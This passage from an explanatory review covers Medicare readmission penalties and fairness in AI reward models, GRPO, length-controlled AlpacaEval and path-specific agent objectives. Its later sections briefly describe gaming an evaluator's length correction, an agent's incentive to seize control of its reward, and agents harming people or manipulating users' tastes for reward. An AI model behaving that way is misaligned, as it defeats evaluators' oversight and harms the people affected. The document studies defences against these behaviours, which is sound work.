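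Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated how much this distorted the penalties of 3,203 hospitals in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. They recalculated each hospital's ratios to adjust for the share of its Medicare patients in private plans. The average penalty would fall by $26,915 a year in the fifth of hospitals with the highest share and rise by $30,736 in the fifth with the lowest. Across all hospitals, the correction would move about $297 million a year, four times as much as the switch to peer grouping did. Peer grouping doesn't fix the problem because a hospital's share of dual-eligible patients is only loosely related to its share of patients in private plans.

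The method assumes that hospitals with many private-plan patients don't also give worse care for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers adjusted for local poverty, hospital size, teaching status and other characteristics, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. If they are right, Congress and Medicare spent years arguing over a correction for poverty while leaving a much larger distortion uncorrected.

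One way to test whether peer grouping affects effort is to compare hospitals on either side of a group boundary. In fiscal year 2019, a hospital where 30.9% of stays were dual-eligible fell into the fourth group and one with 31.1% into the fifth. Their patients were nearly alike, but the second hospital faced an easier standard. If easier standards make hospitals careless, readmissions should later be higher just above the boundary than just below it. A researcher would need to account for hospitals that later changed groups, and with penalties this small the effect might be too slight to detect.

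### The rules for 2026 and 2027

The federal government has since moved away from rewarding hospitals for treating poor patients where it was free to do so. Its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and pays it all back according to their scores. CMS had planned to add a *health equity adjustment*, which would give extra points to hospitals that scored well and treated many dual-eligible patients. It removed the adjustment in its rule for fiscal year 2026, as AHA reported. The removal applied from the 2026 program onward, according to MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*.

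The bonus left the standard unchanged and paid more for meeting it, much like the larger rewards that Jaffery and Gelb Safran proposed. Peer grouping, by contrast, lowers the standard for a hospital with many poor patients whether or not its care is good. People who worry about lower standards had less reason to object to the bonus, although in a program with a fixed pool of money, each bonus would have come out of other hospitals' payments.

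The same rule dropped measures of whether hospitals screen patients for social needs and how many of those screened have them, according to BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS*. Such data might eventually have helped Medicare measure hardship better than Medicaid enrollment does.

Peer grouping survived. Congress wrote the requirement to account for poverty into law, so CMS can't abolish it in an annual payment rule.

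Starting with the fiscal 2027 penalties, CMS includes Medicare Advantage patients in the readmission measures and uses two years of results instead of three, according to Health Capital's *CMS Releases 2026 IPPS Final Rule*. If half of a hospital's Medicare patients are in Medicare Advantage, the yearly count doubles, so two years now include a third more patients than three did before. That should make small hospitals' scores somewhat more reliable. It should also reduce the distortion that Chopra and colleagues describe, because the comparison again includes the healthier people who joined Medicare Advantage.

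The fines still depend only on traditional Medicare payments. KHA, a hospital association, reports that CMS proposed including payments for private-plan patients in the calculation but did not adopt that part. A readmission of a private-plan patient can now raise a hospital's ratio, but the resulting penalty reduces only what traditional Medicare pays. Two hospitals with the same ratios and number of patients can therefore lose very different amounts, depending on how many of their patients are in private plans.

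Under the fiscal year 2027 rule, which CMS issued on July 31, 2026, the value-based purchasing program will also count Medicare Advantage patients when it scores hospitals on deaths after heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and bypass surgery, starting in fiscal year 2032. This change bears on the older worry that hospitals might keep readmissions down by turning away patients who need to come back. A hospital that does so risks losing money under the purchasing program if more of those patients die.

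The other change adds sepsis to the readmission penalties, which leaves fewer illnesses for hospitals to neglect. CMS will send hospitals confidential reports with estimated penalties in fiscal years 2028 and 2029, before sepsis readmissions affect payment in 2030. AHA notes that hospitals got a year longer to prepare than CMS first proposed. Researchers could check whether hospitals with many poor patients reduce sepsis readmissions when they first see the estimates, when the penalties begin, or not at all. Unlike in 2012, those hospitals will know from the start that Medicare is comparing them only with one another.

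## How reward models and AI evaluators handle group information

Peer grouping compares each hospital only with similar ones. Developers usually train chatbots with an even narrower comparison, in which each answer is judged only against other answers to the same prompt. They do this for technical reasons unrelated to fairness, but it affects which gaps between groups the training can correct.

### What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

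To build a reward model, a developer collects prompts with two answers each and asks people which answer they prefer. The developer then fits a model, r, that gives every answer a number, usually by minimizing the *Bradley-Terry* loss. For one pair of answers to a prompt x, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(3 − 1) = 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

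The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss as 3 and 1. A reward model could add 100 points to every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, without fitting people's choices any worse. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that rewards for different prompts therefore need not share a scale.

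This complicates the earlier example of a chatbot whose answers average 70 points for standard English and 60 for a minority dialect. The dialect answers could be worse, or the two sets of scores could be on different scales. Readmission rates don't have this problem, because a readmission counts the same at every hospital.

### Standardizing rewards within each prompt

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids the problem of scale. The "group" in its name is a set of answers to one prompt, not a social group. The chatbot generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and GRPO standardizes the scores:

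standardized reward = (reward − average for this prompt) / standard deviation for this prompt

Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. Suppose the chatbot gives four answers to the same question in standard English and four in dialect, and the two sets of rewards happen to share a scale:

| Prompt | Rewards | Average | Standardized rewards |
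|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7 | 1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| Dialect | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |

The dialect speaker gets much worse answers, but the standardized rewards are identical, so the objective does not reflect the gap. Peer grouping likewise produces no fines when every hospital for the poor has the same ratio of 1.25.

Unlike peer grouping, which stops fining a hospital once it reaches its group's median, GRPO always favors the better answers to a prompt, however good the average already is, so the chatbot can keep improving on dialect prompts. But it can learn only from differences among its own answers. If it misreads a dialect question every time, training favors the best of the misreadings. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every answer is wrong, all the standardized rewards are zero and the chatbot learns nothing from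 that prompt.

### Matched prompts

To find out how group information affects training, Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They drew the underlying requests from public collections of health questions, everyday tasks and facts about well-known people. Each pair has a label that says whether the difference should affect the answer:

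| Label | Pairs | Example | What a good chatbot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Gives both users the same advice |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Uses the information |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either |

An AI model assigned the labels, following a policy the researchers developed with experts. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and the model can label a pair dependent only if it names the specific content that should differ. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use race or gender, the reverse of Nerenz and colleagues' default for hospital scores. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest such labels. Health questions are an obvious example, since including race improved the colorectal cancer forecast.

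The researchers then tested Skywork, a widely used open reward model. They had a chatbot answer the invariant prompts and selected answers that mentioned neither race nor gender. They scored each answer twice, once under each version of its prompt. Because the answer was the same both times, only the prompt could change the score.

| Extra reward under the white or male prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
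| All answers | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Answers the chatbot wrote for white or male users | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers the chatbot wrote for Black or female users | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. This average preference of about 0.24 has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts each prompt's average. The harm comes from the difference between the last two rows, which is the bonus answers get when the reward model scores them under the prompt they were written for. The bonus is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The chatbot's answers differ slightly between groups even when they don't mention the user's race or gender, and the reward model favors answers that match the user's group. GRPO keeps this bonus, so training teaches the chatbot to tailor its answers to the user's group when the group shouldn't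 matter.

Demir and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people, after which it treated groups almost alike but wasn't very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary GRPO then improved its answers to neutral prompts, but also widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals. Three AI judges rated the model's open-ended answers on whether the advice, the tone and the ability it assumed in the user would be the same for the other group, and on whether it made irrelevant comments about race or gender. The ratings fell on all four measures.

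### Making the rewards match

The researchers tried four ways to prevent this, all of which add a comparison between the two prompts in a pair. *Response Matching* penalizes differences in how likely the model is to choose each next word. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she," and misses larger ones that build up over a long answer. One model trained this way assured a white user that race has no bearing on saving money, but referred a Black user to Black-led institutions and said that disciplined saving could close the racial wealth gap.

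*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she," and averages the results. But an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

The other two methods penalize a gap between the average rewards for the two users. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Answers written for the man | Answers written for the woman |
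|---|---|---|
| Scored under the man's prompt | 7 | 5 |
| Scored under the woman's prompt | 6 | 4 |

The answers written for the man are two points better under either prompt, and the woman's prompt lowers every score by one point. *Reward Expectation Matching* compares 7 with 4, so it counts the one-point difference in scale as if it were a difference in quality. *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* compares scores only within each row. With x and x′ for the two prompts, y and y′ for the answers to them, and τ for the swap of gendered or racial words, it minimizes:

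½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

E is the average over the chatbot's answers. In the example, the penalty is ½ × 2² + ½ × (−2)² = 4, and changing the scale under either prompt would not affect it. The method measures how well one user would fare with the answers the other user gets.

The penalty shrinks if the woman's answers improve, but also if the man's get worse. Maryland's readmission policy needed a separate condition to prevent this. Here the ordinary reward remains part of the objective and favors better answers for both. In the experiments, all the methods reached about the same reward on neutral prompts as ordinary training.

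The judges rated the transformed method best, but every method only slowed the growth of the bias. The ratings are also noisy. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect, although averaging over many answers reduces the noise. The swap changes only explicit words, so names and other indirect signs of a user's group remain.

### Questions where the group matters

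The right answer sometimes depends on the group. In the United States, for example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating every group the same, so a chatbot that ignores race and gender altogether would pass most of them.

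Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly, and random guessing would score one third. A second score, *contextual awareness*, falls when a model distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't.

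Four of the benchmark's eight sets test facts, such as which groups hold more than their share of jobs in an occupation. The other four test values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to hire members of an underrepresented group. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some answers the benchmark counts as right, so Wang and colleagues let users choose which sets to apply and advise against averaging them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual sets because a wrong answer may show only that a model doesn't know the fact.

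In tests of ten models, Wang and colleagues found that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing real differences. To guard against this, Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts and applied their matching methods only to the invariant pairs. AI judges rated the models' open-ended answers to dependent prompts about as good as before training, while ordinary training made them worse. But on Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, the model trained with the transformed method got fewer right than the model with ordinary training. Its gap in yes-or-no decisions also grew as large as the other model's.

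### Constraints on the reward model

Demir and colleagues changed only how training uses the reward model, whereas Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change the model itself. They divide facts about people into sensitive attributes, S, which should not influence the result, and one "unrestricted" attribute, U, which may. Their examples of S include gender and race, and those of U are age and education.

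For each pair of answers, the reward model gives the human choice some probability p, such as the 88% above. Choi and colleagues require the average of p to be nearly equal across groups. They offer three versions of the rule:

- *Demographic parity* compares the averages for whole groups.
- *Equalized odds* compares them separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
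- What they call *counterfactual fairness* compares them only among people with the same value of U.

The method enforces the rule by adding a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss and increasing its weight for as long as the model breaks the rule. When there are many groups, it saves computation by comparing each one only with a reference group, so two of the other groups can differ by four points even if each is within two points of the reference.

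Parity among people with the same U is much weaker than the counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed. It needs no causal model, which makes it easier to apply, but it permits any gap that runs through U. Suppose a developer chooses education as U:

| Group | Share with a degree | Average p, people with a degree | Average p, people without | Average p, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
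| A | 75% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 25% | 80% | 60% | 65% |

The reward model predicts group A's preferences ten points better than group B's, which breaks demographic parity. But among people with a degree it does equally well for both groups, and the same is true among people without one, so it satisfies the third rule. If universities used to turn away members of group B, the rule excuses the effect of that exclusion. In Jackson's terms, the developer has made education allowable. The choice of this one attribute determines which differences count as fair, but the word "counterfactual" may lead people to think a causal analysis has settled the question.

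Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people who also reported their backgrounds. They tested them on questions that tempt a model to rely on a stereotype because the text doesn't contain the answer. A lower bias score is better:

| Model | Original bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Parity conditional on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
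| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell with little loss of accuracy, which changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage points on these questions. However, the "original" column shows the language model before any reward training, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints. A separate test on census employment records is more direct because it compares the same kind of model with and without a constraint. Demographic parity cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly.

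Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that a chatbot trained with the constrained reward model will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The guarantee covers the kind of gap the constraint measures. Equal values of p mean the reward model predicts each group's recorded choices equally well, which doesn't establish that each group gets equally good answers. If the people who supplied the preferences marked down good answers to dialect speakers, the constraint doesn't remove that label bias.

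### Dialect

Several studies have tested reward models directly for bias. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten of them the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, with both versions paired with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently, but which version scored higher depended on the subject. On average, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while the dialect version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning, with no clear difference on math.

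These results are weaker evidence about training than they seem, because they compare one answer under two prompts, and GRPO cancels any difference that applies equally to every answer to a prompt. It would matter for training if the reward models ranked answers differently when the question is in dialect, as Demir and colleagues found for race and gender.

Elle also compared single words under one fixed prompt. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna," scored 0.55 higher on average than words found only in the standard texts. Scores under the same prompt are comparable, but the score of a single word is poor evidence of how a reward model scores a whole answer.

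The evidence that dialect speakers get worse answers is stronger. Language models were 3.09 percentage points less accurate on the dialect versions of the problems, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered their accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Elle checked whether the cause was the way models split text into pieces, which works less well for unusual spellings. Forcing nine models to read letter by letter widened the gap in five and narrowed it in four, so text splitting explains little of the gap.

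Models that had not yet been trained with rewards also predicted dialect text less well. So at least part of the problem exists before a reward model is used, and a method that compares answers only within each prompt cannot directly detect it.

### Whose opinions score highest

Opinion questions have no correct answer to compare a reward model's scores with. In an earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle used seven reward models to score each possible reply to survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and measured how close these came to the replies of 60 groups of Americans.

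The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best matched to worst tended to be similar across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for income groups. The models matched people from the South and people with less education best, and matched people at the political extremes less well.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models share Southerners' opinions. A model with no opinions would spread its percentages evenly, and so come closest to whichever groups disagree most among themselves. Most of the data are also from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

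The study also tested telling the models which group the respondent belonged to, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. This barely changed how well the models matched the group's opinions, and in most cases they did better without it. Giving a model a relevant variable helps only if the model has learned how to use it.

Developers usually build reward models on top of existing language models, and some of what a reward model favors comes from that base model rather than from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love," and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of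 "Freedom." Similar differences persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. A developer who balances the preference data across groups may therefore still end up with a reward model that favors values nobody in the data expressed.

### Removing the effect of answer length

Developers also use AI evaluators to compare finished chatbots. In AlpacaEval, a well-known example, an evaluator compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's answers and reports how often the chatbot wins. Evaluators tend to favor long answers, so a chatbot can raise its score by padding. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, remove this effect with a regression:

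log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the general difference in quality between chatbot m and baseline b. The second is the effect of length, where tanh makes very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third accounts for the difficulty of request x. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

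Suppose the quality term is −0.5, the length term is 0.6, and the last term is zero. The log-odds are then 0.1, which gives a win rate of 52%. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and the win rate to 38%. Length is a mediator between the chatbot and the evaluator's verdict, and the correction removes the effect that passes through it. The difficulty of the request stays in the final calculation. Like education in Jackson's blood pressure example, it improves the estimates but doesn't excuse anything.

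The correction worked well. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters may themselves favor long answers, but Medicare has no comparable outside judgment of hospitals to check its adjustments against.

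Dubois and colleagues also found that a developer could game the correction by making a chatbot cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly. Because its bad answers would all be short, the regression would attribute their low scores to length, and the correction would restore the lost points. The researchers limit this by holding the length effect close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger one, so that the formula attributes failures to the chatbot first.

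A related problem arises when a chatbot always writes at the same length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that adjusting for length requires both long and short answers from each chatbot, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. The same problem arises in adjusting a hospital's score for patient poverty if the hospital treats only poor patients.

### What a correction for dialect or reading level would excuse

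Evaluators could easily add a user's dialect to such a regression. Suppose two chatbots each win 60% of comparisons when users write in standard English, but when users write in dialect, the first wins 55% and the second 30%. If one request in five is in dialect, their overall win rates are 59% and 54%.

A regression that estimates a separate dialect effect for each chatbot, as AlpacaEval does for length, would raise both chatbots to 60% and entirely excuse the second for serving dialect speakers badly. A single dialect effect shared by all chatbots would excuse only the average drop, so the second would still rank below the first. Within-hospital adjustment for poverty works similarly.

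Adjusting for a variable makes more sense when the variable is a feature of the answer that the evaluator is prejudiced against. If a chatbot replies in the user's dialect, and the evaluator marks down dialect regardless of content, the lost points don't reflect worse help.

Low scores on answers to people who read with difficulty can reflect both a biased evaluator and worse answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature, such as technical jargon, while staying otherwise as similar as possible, and then compared the judgments of reward models and AI evaluators with those of human readers. Across five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and reward models disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. An evaluator that favors jargon will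 underrate a clear answer to someone who reads with difficulty. But a chatbot may also give such people less informative answers, and adjusting for reading level would excuse that too.

Rewriting answers could help separate an evaluator's penalty for simple language from differences in content. Suppose answers to people who write simply score ten points lower than other answers. Researchers rewrite a set of answers in simpler language without changing the content, and the evaluator scores the rewrites four points lower than the originals, while human readers score them the same. The fair correction adds back four points and leaves the other six. A regression on reading level could add back all ten. The test works only if the rewriting preserves the content, which human readers have to judge.

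Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples from their rewritten answers, with the exaggerated version marked as worse. Disagreement with human readers fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Rewards that ignore chosen effects

Setting the length difference to zero stops a chatbot from earning points through length. Researchers have applied the same idea to AI agents, which act over time and can change their surroundings. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used causal diagrams to examine whether hiring software has an incentive to use an applicant's ethnicity and whether an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed training agents to maximize only part of their effect on the reward.

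"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. People's political beliefs are an example. A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In symbols, the agent maximizes U(a, Z(ā)), where a is its action, Z is the delicate part, and ā is the default. The same kind of nested counterfactual separates the fair and unfair routes from group membership to pay.

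In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. With a path-specific objective, the designer calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the objective removes only the reason to push.

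To calculate such a reward, the designer must know how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. When effects build up over several steps, the designer can't learn this from experiments alone, so Farquhar and colleagues use simulations or approximations, such as assuming that the delicate part doesn't change.

They also tested the method on a simulated article recommender. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an ordinary system gains by making their tastes narrower and easier to predict. Treating tastes as delicate slowed this drift with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But the drift didn't stop, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the reward for an effect doesn't prevent it, so the method is safe only where accidental influence does little harm.

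The same limit would apply to a chatbot that learns from its users' average satisfaction. It could raise the average by driving away dialect speakers, whose questions it often misreads. A designer could remove that incentive by calculating satisfaction as if the mix of users had stayed the same. But dialect speakers might still leave, because the chatbot would still misread their questions.
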